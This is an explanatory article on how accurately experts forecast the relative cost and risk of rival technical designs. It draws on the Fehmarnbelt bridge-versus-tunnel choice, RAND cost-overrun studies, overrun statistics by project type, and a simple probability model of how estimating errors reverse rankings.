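# How reliably experts predict which technical approach will prove cheaper or safer

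## What experts are asked to predict, and how their answers are scored

A technical approach is one of several designs or methods that could serve the same purpose. For example, traffic can cross a strait on a bridge or through a tunnel, and a utility can replace a coal plant with reactors or wind turbines. Somebody has to choose years before anyone can know the final cost or the accident record, so the choice depends on a comparative forecast, a prediction that one approach will turn out cheaper, safer or more successful than another. Most of these forecasts come from experts who have designed, priced or run similar projects. How much the forecasts deserve trust depends a good deal on exactly what the experts had to predict and how their answers are scored.

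### A bridge or a tunnel

The Fehmarnbelt is a strait in the Baltic Sea, about 18 km wide, between the Danish island of Lolland and the German island of Fehmarn. In September 2008 Denmark and Germany signed a treaty to cross it with a four-lane motorway and a two-track railway. Femern A/S, the Danish state-owned company responsible for the link, set one team to work on a cable-stayed bridge and another on an immersed tunnel. The deck of a cable-stayed bridge hangs from towers by straight cables. Builders assemble an immersed tunnel from concrete elements that they cast on land, float out and lower into a trench in the seabed.

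A bridge was the early favourite for the Fehmarn Belt link. The Danish Ministry of Transport's *Economic Assessment of a Fixed Link across the Fehmarn Belt* concluded that a bridge would very likely bring European countries a net benefit, while a tunnel's net benefit would probably be about zero. Wallis (2010), in *Cost comparison for Femarnbelt link options*, reported that the bridge's initial cost advantage of more than €1 billion disappeared during the design work, and that the teams' final estimates were 37.9 billion Danish kroner for the tunnel and 38.5 billion for the bridge. ABC News, in *The Danish king inaugurates the first element of a road-and-rail tunnel*, dates the decision to build the tunnel to 2011.

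Deciding which option was better meant answering several questions. Femern A/S's *Comparison of the main solutions* (2013), part of the application for planning approval, added a bored tunnel as a third option and rated all three in seven areas. The table gives the costs and the ranks that differed most between the options.

| From the comparison by Femern A/S | Immersed tunnel | Bored tunnel | Cable-stayed bridge |
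|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (€ million, 2008 prices) | 5,464 | 6,818 | 5,541 |
| Operation and maintenance over 30 years | 2,211 | 2,727 | 1,815 |
| Total over 30 years | 7,675 | 9,545 | 7,356 |
| Rank for construction method | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank for transport, including safety | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank for environmental impact | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Overall rank | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The immersed tunnel is €77 million cheaper to build, but the bridge is €319 million cheaper over thirty years. Femern A/S judged the two equal on cost because the bridge carried more technical risk, which might raise its construction cost. Femern A/S's *Immersed tube recommended for Femern link* (2010) put construction time at six years for the bridge and six and a half for the tunnel. Tunnels were rated slightly safer because drivers in them face no ice or fog and there are no piers for ships to hit.

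The remaining question was whether each design would work. The bored tunnel would have needed six boring machines, each cutting about 10 km through mixed ground and boulders under high water pressure, and nobody had designed such machines before. The bridge would have required lifting sections of about 8,000 tonnes up to 70 m above the sea with equipment that did not yet exist. The immersed tunnel relied on a method that Danish builders had already used under the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, but at depths of 30 to 40 m instead of about 10 m. Femern A/S judged the immersed tunnel's risks the most manageable of the three because of that experience.

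### Level and ranking

A forecast about competing designs contains two predictions, and an expert can get one right and the other wrong. The first is the level, which is the size of a cost or risk, such as €5,464 million or one serious accident in a thousand years. The second is the ranking, which is the order of the options by that cost or risk.

Suppose an engineer expects design A to cost €100 million and design B €130 million. The owner, unusually, builds both, and A costs €210 million and B €260 million. Both estimates were far too low. The cost factor, meaning the final cost divided by the first estimate, is 2.1 for A and 2.0 for B. But the engineer correctly predicted that A would be cheaper, so an owner who followed the advice and built only A would have chosen well. If A had still cost €210 million but B had cost €160 million, the estimate for B would have been much more accurate,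 but the engineer would have been wrong about which design was cheaper.

What decides the matter is how unequal the two errors are. If A has the lower estimate, the ranking survives as long as

(cost factor of A) ÷ (cost factor of B) < (estimate for B) ÷ (estimate for A).

In the example the right-hand side is 1.3, so A's cost factor may exceed B's by up to 30%. In Femern A/S's investment figures, the bridge costs only 1.014 times as much as the immersed tunnel, so the order would reverse if the tunnel's cost factor exceeded the bridge's by more than 1.4%. The company called the difference too small to separate the two reliably. The bored tunnel, at 1.25 times, is more clearly the most expensive, but even a gap of that size can disappear. According to Global Highways (2012), the bridge estimate had risen by €765 million to €5.16 billion, and the tunnel estimate had fallen by €496 million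 to €5.08 billion. The tunnel estimate was originally about 27% higher than the bridge estimate, and that gap disappeared before construction began.

A ranking alone also doesn't show how far apart the options are, as Femern A/S warned readers about its own ranks. The options ranked first and third can differ by almost nothing or by a billion euros.

### Ranges, calibration and overconfidence

All the Fehmarnbelt costs above are point estimates, single numbers that don't show uncertainty. A range gives more information. An expert who gives a 90% range of €80 million to €120 million is claiming a nine-in-ten chance that the true cost falls in that range. Confirming or refuting that claim takes a set of results, because even a good forecaster should miss one time in ten. Here are ten invented forecasts from one expert, in millions of euros.

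| Project | 90% range | Actual cost | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–60 | 52 | yes |
| 2 | 90–130 | 128 | yes |
| 3 | 15–22 | 31 | no |
| 4 | 200–280 | 245 | yes |
| 5 | 55–75 | 71 | yes |
| 6 | 300–400 | 520 | no |
| 7 | 25–35 | 27 | yes |
| 8 | 110–150 | 190 | no |
| 9 | 70–100 | 96 | yes |
| 10 | 500–650 | 810 | no |

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches the results. A well-calibrated expert would have about nine of the ten costs fall inside their ranges, but this expert had six. Experts are overconfident when their ranges are so narrow that the truth falls outside them too often. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation here. If each range really had a 90% chance of holding the result, and the ten results were independent, six or fewer hits would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Eight or fewer would occur 26% of the time, so a score of eight is weak evidence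 either way. Ten projects hit by the same burst of inflation are not independent, and are closer to one test than to ten.

All four misses were also on the high side, which suggests optimism bias, a systematic tendency to estimate costs, times or risks too low. Ranges that were merely too narrow would miss in both directions. Equal optimism about every option doesn't change their ranking, but overconfidence, which makes the ranges too narrow, hides how much the options overlap and leads readers to see a clear winner where there isn't one. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, since anyone can achieve it by giving ranges too wide to help with a decision.

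### How an elicitation runs

When a decision justifies the effort, analysts collect such ranges through a fixed procedure called expert elicitation. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probabilities. He warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for the research itself. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make an informed prediction from those on which no one does.

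Analysts first choose a panel of experts. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, reviewed elicitations about solar, nuclear, biofuel and other energy technologies, and found panels of three to 163 experts, with an average of 18. Experts on a new technology have read the same papers and seen the same pilot plants, so they tend to make similar errors, and the gain in precision from adding experts shrinks quickly after the third or fourth. Variety helps more than size, because for some technologies experts from companies, universities and government give systematically different answers.

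Next, the quantity must be defined clearly enough to pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, which requires that everyone be able to agree on the true value once the event has happened. "The cost of the tunnel" fails because it doesn't specify the price year or whether to include the approach roads and thirty years of maintenance. Maintenance was enough to reverse the cost ranking of the options for the Fehmarnbelt crossing. The question must also state the conditions experts should assume, such as the size of a government research budget. Otherwise, each expert's answer will also depend on an unstated forecast of that budget.

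Analysts commonly put questions to experts in one of two ways. They may ask for low, middle and high values, typically the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The expert sees a 10% chance that the true value is below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance that it is above the 90th, so the range between them is an 80% range and should contain eight results in ten. Alternatively, analysts may name a figure and ask how likely the technology is to reach it. Percentile questions are more prone to overconfidence, while a named figure may act as an anchor, a starting number that people don't adjust enough. Some analysts therefore ask about extreme outcomes first, so that experts consider a wide range of possibilities before settling on a middle value, and most test the questions on a few experts beforehand.

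Analysts can check experts' calibration by adding questions whose answers the analysts already know. But experts who give good ranges on those questions may not do so for the price of a technology in 2050. Verdolini and colleagues also report that overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task and falls with repetition and steady feedback. Someone who estimates sea crossings may wait twenty years for the kind of feedback a weather forecaster gets the next morning.

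Finally, someone has to decide whether and how to combine the answers. Morgan prefers to show decision makers each expert's distribution, so that disagreement stays visible. Others have the experts discuss their answers until they reach a consensus, take a simple average, or give more weight to experts who did well on the test questions. The simple average performs well compared with more elaborate formulas.

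Cost estimates for individual technologies do not automatically produce a ranking. Verdolini and colleagues warn that the costs they collected cannot be compared directly between technologies, because the solar figures cover the full cost of generating a unit of electricity apart from grid integration, while the nuclear figures cover the capital cost and omit fuel, operation and waste storage. Separate ranges can mislead even when the definitions match. Suppose an expert estimates €80–140 million for one design and €90–150 million for another. The ranges mostly overlap, but if most of the uncertainty is about the price of steel, which would move both costs together, the expert may still be nearly certain that the first is cheaper. Experts who are asked about one technology at a time have no chance to say how likely the first is to cost less than the second.

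### Why the record is hard to read

Reviewing old decisions and counting the correct ones rarely settles how reliable experts are, and the Fehmarnbelt crossing shows why.

Amundsen (2026), in *Femern Bælt*, reported on 20 November 2026 that four of the tunnel's 89 elements were in place, just under 900 m of 18 km, and that cars would be able to use it in 2032 at the earliest, compared with a previous target of 2029. Dagens PS's *Snabbvägen till Tyskland försenad tre år* put the pace so far at one element every seven weeks, compared with the one every 22 days needed to place the rest before 2032 begins. Builders cannot place the fifth element until the rubber gasket on the fourth is repaired. Mikkel Hemmingsen, who heads Femern A/S's parent company Sund & Bælt, conceded in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* that lowering the elements had been harder than planned, because builders had tried the method only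 in the much shallower Øresund. In 2013 this operation had looked the most manageable, and on present evidence the planners underestimated its risk.

Nobody can say whether they got the ranking wrong, because the bridge was never built and no crane has tried to lift its 8,000-tonne sections. A tunnel that costs twice its estimate is still the right choice if the bridge would have cost two and a half times its own. This problem of the unbuilt alternative affects almost every decision of this kind, because people choose one option to avoid paying for both.

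It helps a little to sort the causes of a delay or overrun by whether they would have affected both options. In Sund & Bælt's *New phase in the Fehmarnbelt project* (2026), the owner lists Covid-19, inflation, the war in Ukraine and German environmental requirements among the things its next plan must absorb. A bridge would have faced most of these too, so they affect the size of the overrun or delay far more than the ranking of bridge and tunnel. Femern A/S's *The Fehmarnbelt Tunnel will open in two stages* attributes a delay of about two years to problems with the specialised immersion vessel, which a bridge would not have needed. But a bridge would have had its own problems, and there is no list of them to compare with the tunnel's.

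Designs also change between the forecast and the result. The early tunnel concept included an artificial island in mid-strait for a ventilation shaft. Cleaner car engines and low traffic forecasts allowed the designers to replace it with fans in the tunnel ceiling, which cut the concrete in the elements by about 10%. The people who priced the earlier version were pricing a different tunnel, so it is not obvious that they made an error. A rejected design's estimate stays at its most optimistic because no one updates it after the decision, while the chosen design's estimate is revised as problems emerge. Ten years later, the rejected design can look like a bargain that should have been chosen.

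Famous cases also make experts look worse than they are, because writers keep returning to great misjudgements, such as the French attempt to dig a sea-level canal through Panama, while correct choices leave little to write about. Projects abandoned halfway have the opposite effect, since many of them never produce a final cost and so are missing from the statistics.

### The evidence that remains

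Sometimes both rival designs get built, because a government pays for two or because different owners make different choices. These cases give the most direct evidence of whether experts ranked the designs correctly, since both outcomes can be observed. They are scarce, though, and the two projects are seldom closely comparable. The Øresund link includes a bridge and an immersed tunnel, but they cross different stretches of water, so their costs cannot show which would have been cheaper in the same place. Owners may also pay for two designs because experts couldn't tell which was better, in which case these pairs are harder to rank than most.

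Far more evidence compares forecasts for one approach with the outcome of that same approach. Researchers can gather hundreds of such records and measure cost factors, calibration and optimism bias with some precision. But these records concern the level of cost or risk rather than the ranking of options, and they cover only the options that somebody chose. They bear on ranking indirectly, through the spread of the errors. If cost factors for similar projects range from 1.1 to 3, an estimated advantage of 20% is weak grounds for preferring one design. If the factors cluster tightly around 2, the same advantage is much stronger grounds, even though every estimate was only about half the actual cost.

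Controlled tests measure directly how well experts rank options. A researcher assembles pairs of options that have both been tried, hides the results, and asks experts to pick the better option in each pair. Some recent studies have done this with AI research ideas. Every expert judges the same pairs, and guessing gives a baseline of 50%. The researcher can also choose how many pairs to include. On 100 pairs, someone guessing at random will score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, but in a smaller test, luck can easily look like skill. These tests are less realistic than actual project decisions, because the options have to be small enough for someone to have tried both and the experts risk nothing by being wrong. The results also usually arrive within weeks or months, whereas the engineers who compared the bridge and the tunnel in 2010 still have no final cost for either.

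## How accurate first cost estimates of new projects have been

In the 1950s the US Air Force bought new aircraft and missiles year after year, which produced many early cost estimates. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, was among the first to collect such estimates and compare them with later figures.

### Twenty-two weapons of the 1950s

Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, examined nine fighters, three bombers, four cargo and tanker aircraft and six missiles. Their colleague Eugene Brussell had found the earliest and latest available estimates of each system's average production cost per unit, excluding development costs. Across the 22 systems, the latest estimate was on average 6.5 times the earliest. The average falls to about 4 times without one missile, whose latest estimate was 57.6 times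 its earliest.

These raw factors exaggerate the error. Prices rose by an average of 28% between the first estimate and the last. The Air Force also tended to buy far fewer units than planned, largely because they were turning out so expensive, and a shorter production run makes each unit cost more. Brussell and another analyst, Robert Summers, separately corrected the same data for both effects. One got a mean factor of 3.2 and the other 2.4. For the worst missile, their corrected factors were 14.7 and 6.4, so the results depended considerably on the analyst's judgement.

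Marshall and Meckling describe the corrected increases as 240 to 300%, which is too high, because factors of 2.4 and 3.2 are increases of 140% and 220%. The means are also a poor guide to the typical system. The median factor is about 1.5 on either analyst's figures, so half the systems rose in cost by less than roughly 50%. Only five or six of the 22 at least tripled in cost.

Technical experts then sorted the systems by how large a technical advance each one attempted.

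| Technical advance | Systems | Mean factor, first analyst | Mean factor, second analyst | Range, first analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1–2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.0–14.7 |

Cargo and tanker aircraft mostly used engines that were already flying in other aircraft, and their mean factor was only 1.2. Missiles needed guidance computers and propulsion systems that engineers had little experience of building, and their mean factor was 6.4 or 4.1, depending on the analyst. The costs of individual ambitious systems were also much harder to predict. On the first analyst's figures, four of the ten ended within about 10% of their first estimate, while another cost almost fifteen times its estimate. For three of those four, the earliest available estimate came from late in the programme, when costs were easier to predict. The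 experts who rated the technical advances may also have known which programmes had gone badly, which would make the link between ambition and cost overruns look stronger than it was.

The records had other problems. Some of the "latest" figures were still estimates, because the Air Force had cancelled the programme or not finished it. Brussell could not always tell whether an estimator had included spare parts or particular subsystems. Marshall and Meckling argued that such defects would matter if typical errors were about 25%, but that the actual errors were too large for the defects to change the conclusion. That defence is reasonable for the missile figures but less convincing for cargo aircraft, whose average error was about 20%.

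Predicted delivery dates were also too optimistic. The ten systems for which Marshall and Meckling had usable dates were all late, by two years on average and five years at worst. On average they took 1.5 times as long as predicted. Performance forecasts were much more accurate. Most systems fell short in some respect, often reliability, but usually by a small amount, and a few exceeded their targets. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing a performance requirement than for missing a budget or a deadline, so when a design ran into trouble they usually spent more money and time on it.

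Marshall and Meckling distrusted assurances that a weapon was "technically feasible", partly because engineers with unlimited money and time can achieve almost anything that physics allows. A forecast that something is feasible fails the clarity test unless it includes a cost and a date.

### The weapons of the 1960s

The US Department of Defense introduced stricter programme reviews in 1961, and RAND later checked whether forecasts had improved. In *System Acquisition Strategies* (1971), Perry, Smith and colleagues collected data on 24 army, navy and air force systems, but lacked complete costs for some. After correction for inflation and quantities, costs had grown by about 40% on average and schedules by about 15%. Performance was on target on average, but individual results ranged from about half to twice the target.

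The average overrun, at 40%, was much lower than in the 1950s, but the Department of Defense had also become less ambitious. RAND staff rated the technical advance that each programme attempted on a scale from 1 to 20, and the average fell from 12.2 for the 1950s systems to 8.9 for those of the 1960s. In *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, Harman and Henrichsen (1970) took this into account for 15 of the newer programmes and found that programmes of similar length and difficulty exceeded their estimates by roughly the same proportion in both decades. The reviews had probably screened out some of the riskiest projects without improving the estimates for the rest. The ratings came from a small survey within RAND, and Harman and Henrichsen acknowledged that they were crude.

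Perry and colleagues concluded that when a programme scored above 12 on this scale and lasted more than five years, its initial cost estimate was close to worthless. They also showed that the cost factor depends heavily on which estimate is treated as the initial one. For the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile, they listed five factors, ranging from 1.49 to 7.10, based on estimates from different dates.

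### First-of-a-kind chemical plants

Military contractors of that period often worked under cost-plus contracts, which reimbursed their costs, so they lost little by estimating low. Chemical and oil companies were spending their own money, so one might expect them to estimate more carefully. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) tested this with confidential records from 34 companies. Most of the plants were pioneer plants, the first to use a new process commercially. The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 plants.

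Merrow and colleagues first removed the effects of inflation, later regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes to what the plant would produce or how much. Together these explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The table shows the remaining shortfall.

| Stage of the estimate | Estimates | Average estimate, as % of final cost | Range that engineers conventionally expected |
|---|---|---|---|
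| 0 (research and development) | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
| 1 | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| 2 | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| 3 | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

If an estimate covers 49% of the final cost, the project costs about twice its estimate, a cost factor of about 2. The estimates improved as the engineers learned more, but at every stage the average estimate was below the bottom of the expected range. The companies' engineers were therefore both optimistic and overconfident. A company that compared processes early, when switching was still cheap, was using its least reliable estimates.

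Much of the error was predictable. Merrow and colleagues explained 83% of the variation in accuracy with a formula based on a handful of characteristics, including the share of the cost in commercially unproven technology, the number of process steps and how thoroughly engineers had studied the site. For every additional 10% of the estimated cost that went into unproven technology, the estimate covered about three percentage points less of the final cost. They tested the formula on the same 106 estimates they had used to derive it, so it would probably do worse on new plants.

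Performance was a bigger problem for these plants than for weapons. More than half missed their production targets in the second six months after start-up. The estimates also did not improve over the roughly twelve years of data. Merrow and colleagues suggested that many companies kept poor records of past estimates and treated each bad project as a special case.

### Overruns by type of project

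Modern datasets are much larger and include many projects that involve no new technology. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They adjusted for inflation and used the estimate made at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. The table shows about half of the types.

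| Type of project | Projects | Mean cost factor | Share more than 50% over estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 1.18 | 15% |
| Bridges | 61 | 1.26 | 21% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 1.36 | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
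| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

The average nuclear plant cost more than twice its estimate, while the average solar farm came in almost exactly on budget. The solar figure comes from only 41 projects, and its 2% is a single project, but the difference from nuclear power is too large for the small sample to explain. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* reported almost identical earlier figures from Flyvbjerg's database, with average overruns of 120% for nuclear, 13% for wind and 1% for solar.

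Agreement between two editions of one database is weak confirmation. A separate study of energy projects, *Beyond economies of scale*, also ranked nuclear worst and solar best, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). AEA reports that the study's average cost overrun for nuclear projects was 102.5%.

Overruns are less common than these averages suggest. Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) went over their estimates, and a minority with very large overruns accounts for much of the average. The 4,677 computing projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, but the most common result was close to 1.0 times. For hydroelectric dams, the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives a mean overrun of 96%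 and a median of 32%. According to *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), two in ten large dams cost more than double their estimates, and one in ten more than triple. Raising every dam estimate by the mean overrun would therefore give figures too high for most dams and far too low for the worst ones.

Averages for one type of project also hide differences between designs. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecasting* analysed 202 nuclear construction projects. For pressurised water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, the mean overrun was 95% and the median 47%. For boiling water reactors, the mean was 179% and the median 119%, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. Overruns also varied by region and were lowest in Japan.

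The same analysis found no significant difference in cost overruns between first-of-a-kind reactors and later ones, but it had cost data for only seven first-of-a-kind reactors, which Oxford Global Projects called too few for a reliable estimate. RAND's findings on weapons and chemical plants seem to contradict this result and are better evidence about new technology, even though they are decades old.

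### The dispute over baselines and samples

Critics have attacked both the overrun statistics and Flyvbjerg's conclusions from them. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the case for the planning fallacy as the main cause of overruns rests on flawed data and methods. The planning fallacy is optimism bias about one's own plans despite knowing that similar projects ran over. The exchange became bitter. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors published a detailed reply, and later wrote that the critics' failure to answer it showed that they couldn't.

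One disagreement is over which estimate researchers should use as the baseline for measuring the final cost. Owners produce a rough figure when they first consider a project, a better one when they decide to build and another when they sign contracts. The critics argue that an early estimate and the final bill can be for two different projects, as with the redesigned Fehmarnbelt tunnel.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend using the estimate at the time of the investment decision as the baseline, because it shows whether the people who approved the project were well informed. A later baseline, such as the winning bid, introduces a different error because contractors may bid low to get the work. An earlier baseline would make the overruns significantly larger.

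Marshall and Meckling had already encountered the critics' objection among weapons estimators, who excused their errors by saying they had priced a different product. Marshall and Meckling answered that officials had used the estimate as the price of a weapon with a certain performance by a certain date, so it was fair to judge it that way. This seems right for choosing between technical approaches, because an owner who needs a crossing or a power plant has to pay for whatever changes make it work. By the same standard, the figures in Flyvbjerg's table probably understate the error that matters for such choices, because owners usually settle on a technology before the final investment decision.

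The second disagreement is about which projects get into the sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept only projects with good written records. They expect true overruns to be worse than their sample shows, because organisations that keep and share good records are probably better managed than most. The sample could also overstate overruns, because some of the data come from auditors, who may pay more attention to projects in trouble. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that their results held across different kinds of source, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

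National datasets can show much smaller overruns. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5%, close to Flyvbjerg's average for roads, and 32% of the projects finished up to 20% below their estimates. Critics have good reason to object when people use a figure for one kind of project, measured from one baseline, to make claims about megaprojects in general. But the dispute does not eliminate the difference in overruns between nuclear and solar power.

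### Optimism, salesmanship and changing designs

Large errors are easy to understand when a technology is new, but Marshall and Meckling thought it was harder to explain why so many of them went in the same direction.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) argued that promoters of transport projects deliberately understate costs to win approval, a practice called strategic underestimation. Honest errors, it argued, should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn from experience, and neither had happened. But sincere optimism can also push every estimate downwards. Learning also requires feedback, and Merrow and colleagues found that many companies kept hardly any. Critics called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy because it leaves out how large projects develop. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear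 Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Love, 2018) puts more weight on a project's scope and content than on its planners' behaviour.

RAND's work provides some evidence for that view. Perry and colleagues attributed about half of the cost growth in 1960s weapons to changes in what the military wanted after development had started, about a third to unexpected technical difficulties, and only about 15% to errors in the estimating itself. Merrow and colleagues, however, found that scope changes were a minor cause of overruns at chemical plants. The findings differ partly because Merrow and colleagues counted a scope change only when the owner chose to alter the plant's product or capacity. If engineers discovered that a vessel needed a more expensive alloy, that counted as cost growth. Chemical companies also had less reason to change their plans partway through a project, whereas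 the military had to respond to new enemy technology such as radar.

The chemical plants also offer the most direct evidence on deliberately lowered estimates. In several cases managers rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back. The estimators then usually cut the allowance for unforeseen costs and replaced cautious assumptions with optimistic ones. The original estimates had usually been too low already, and the new ones were even further off. Merrow and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis, but the earliest of the remaining estimates still covered only 49% of the final cost on average. Evidently, estimates could be far too low even when no manager had asked for a lower one. Some of the remaining estimators may have lowered their figures without being asked, since projects inside a company also compete for money.

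Incentives also don't explain why some projects exceed their estimates by so much more than others. Makers of cargo aircraft and makers of missiles both wanted Air Force contracts, yet costs rose by a mean factor of 1.2 for cargo aircraft and at least 4.1 for missiles. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the Air Force could buy commercial aircraft instead and would have had little reason to continue with a cargo plane whose cost had soared. Developers of solar farms want approval as much as developers of nuclear plants do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who are among the best-known proponents of strategic underestimation as an explanation for overruns, now attribute the difference between solar and nuclear overruns mainly to design, because a solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, while most nuclear plants are largely custom-built.

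Evidence for honest optimism alone is harder to find. *Should we build more large dams?* reports an average overrun of 11% for 40 North American dams and 104% for dams elsewhere. Experts may have based their forecasts on familiar North American cases and adjusted too little for other countries. However, the regional difference was no longer significant after controlling for project size and other factors.

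The evidence suggests that novelty and unfinished design mostly determine how large an error is, while optimism and the wish for approval make estimates too low. These causes probably reinforce each other, because outsiders find it hardest to challenge a low estimate when nobody has built the thing before. Evidence from the time, such as the chemical companies' rejected estimates, is needed to show whether an estimator believed the original number, because an overrun alone can't show this.

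### The small reactors planned for Idaho

These causes are hard to separate, as a recent nuclear project shows. NuScale Power, an American company, designed a small modular reactor that could be built in a factory and shipped to its site. Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of local utilities, planned to install the first modules in Idaho.

| Date of estimate | Planned plant | Estimated cost | Cost per kilowatt |
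|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 modules, 720 megawatts | $6.1 billion | about $8,500 |
| 2021 | 6 modules, 462 megawatts | $5.3 billion | about $11,500 |
| January 2023 | 6 modules, 462 megawatts | $9.3 billion | about $20,100 |

Between 2020 and 2023 the estimated total cost of the NuScale plant rose by about half. The estimated cost per kilowatt rose more, by a factor of 2.4, because the planned plant had shrunk. The utilities blamed the last increase on higher interest rates and more expensive steel and other materials. The target price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and the utilities and NuScale cancelled the project in November 2023.

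For *Expert assessments of the cost of light water small modular reactors* (2013), Abdulla, Azevedo and Morgan interviewed 16 experts with access to engineering and cost studies of such reactors. The experts' middle estimates ranged from $4,000 to $16,300 per kilowatt for a 45-megawatt reactor, the size of NuScale's module at the time, and from $3,200 to $7,100 per kilowatt for a 225-megawatt design.

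The utilities' last figure is above even the highest of these, but the two are not directly comparable. The experts estimated overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, and used the prices of a decade earlier. On the same basis, the 2023 figure would be closer to the top of their range and might fall inside it. The most useful result in 2013 was that the experts' estimates for the same reactor differed by a factor of four, which was good reason to distrust any single figure. Because the project was cancelled, there will be no final cost to show which estimate was closest.

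## When estimating errors lead to the wrong choice

The estimates for two designs can both be far too low and still rank the designs correctly. Basic probability theory shows how often this happens.

### From two errors to one ranking

Suppose design A will cost €100 million and design B €130 million, and an engineer estimates both. Cost estimates miss by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so the calculation is easier with natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The true gap between the designs, d, is the logarithm of 1.3, or 0.262. The standard deviation of the error in log cost is s. If s is 0.5 and there is no bias, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the true cost. The correlation between the two errors, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both estimates always miss by the same factor.

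The engineer ranks the designs wrongly when the difference between the two errors outweighs d. The variance of each error is s², so the difference between two unrelated errors has a variance of 2s². Correlation removes the part that affects both estimates and leaves 2s²(1 − r). If the errors follow a normal distribution,

chance of a correct ranking = Φ(d ÷ (s × √(2(1 − r)))).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

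With s at 0.5 and unrelated errors, d ÷ 0.707 = 0.37, which gives the engineer a 64% chance of picking the cheaper design. If r is 0.8, d ÷ 0.316 = 0.83, and the chance rises to 80%. It rises because most of the error now cancels in the comparison, even though the individual estimates are no more accurate. The table gives the chance of a correct ranking for other gaps, with s still at 0.5.

| True cost ratio | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
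|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| 1.3 | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 79% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% | 99% |

A spread of 0.5 is realistic for new technology. For the 1950s weapons that Marshall and Meckling studied, the second analyst's corrected factors give an s of about 0.4 for small technical advances, 0.6 for medium ones and 0.9 for large ones. If s is 0.9 and the errors are unrelated, the chance of correctly ranking two designs whose costs differ by 30% is only 58%.

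The correlation between the errors in rival designs' estimates is hard to measure, because both designs have to be built. But analysts can change an assumption that affects every option and see whether the ranking changes. In *Is CBA Ranking of Transport Investments Robust?*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Lundberg (2014) varied the assumptions about car ownership, driving costs and the relative values of different benefits, and found that the cost-benefit rankings of transport projects changed little. That supports the idea that shared errors largely cancel when options are compared, but it doesn't test errors specific to one project, such as overlooking bad ground under a tunnel.

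### When one design is more underestimated than the other

The formula allows for bias as long as both estimates are too low by the same proportion. However, novel designs tend to exceed their estimates by more than familiar ones. The second analyst's mean cost factors for weapons were 3.4 when developers attempted a large technical advance and 1.4 when they attempted a small one. If an ambitious design is estimated at €50 million and a modest one at €100 million, these factors give expected final costs of €170 million and €140 million. The ambitious design is then expected to cost about 21% more, although its estimate was half as large. With the first analyst's factors, 5.0 and 1.3, it would be expected to cost 92% more.

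This illustration uses averages, and a few disasters dominate the average for ambitious weapons. If each of the ten ambitious systems is paired with each of the six modest ones, and the ambitious system always starts at half the modest one's price, the second analyst's figures make the ambitious system more expensive in 30 of the 60 pairs and cheaper in 28, with two ties. The ambitious design would therefore be cheaper about half the time, but its worst outcomes are so expensive that an owner who repeatedly chose it would lose money on average.

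The odds are worse for decisions made early. Without the three ambitious systems whose first available estimates came late in the programme, the more ambitious system ends up more expensive in 30 of 42 pairs. The sample is small and covers one air force in one decade, so these proportions are rough.

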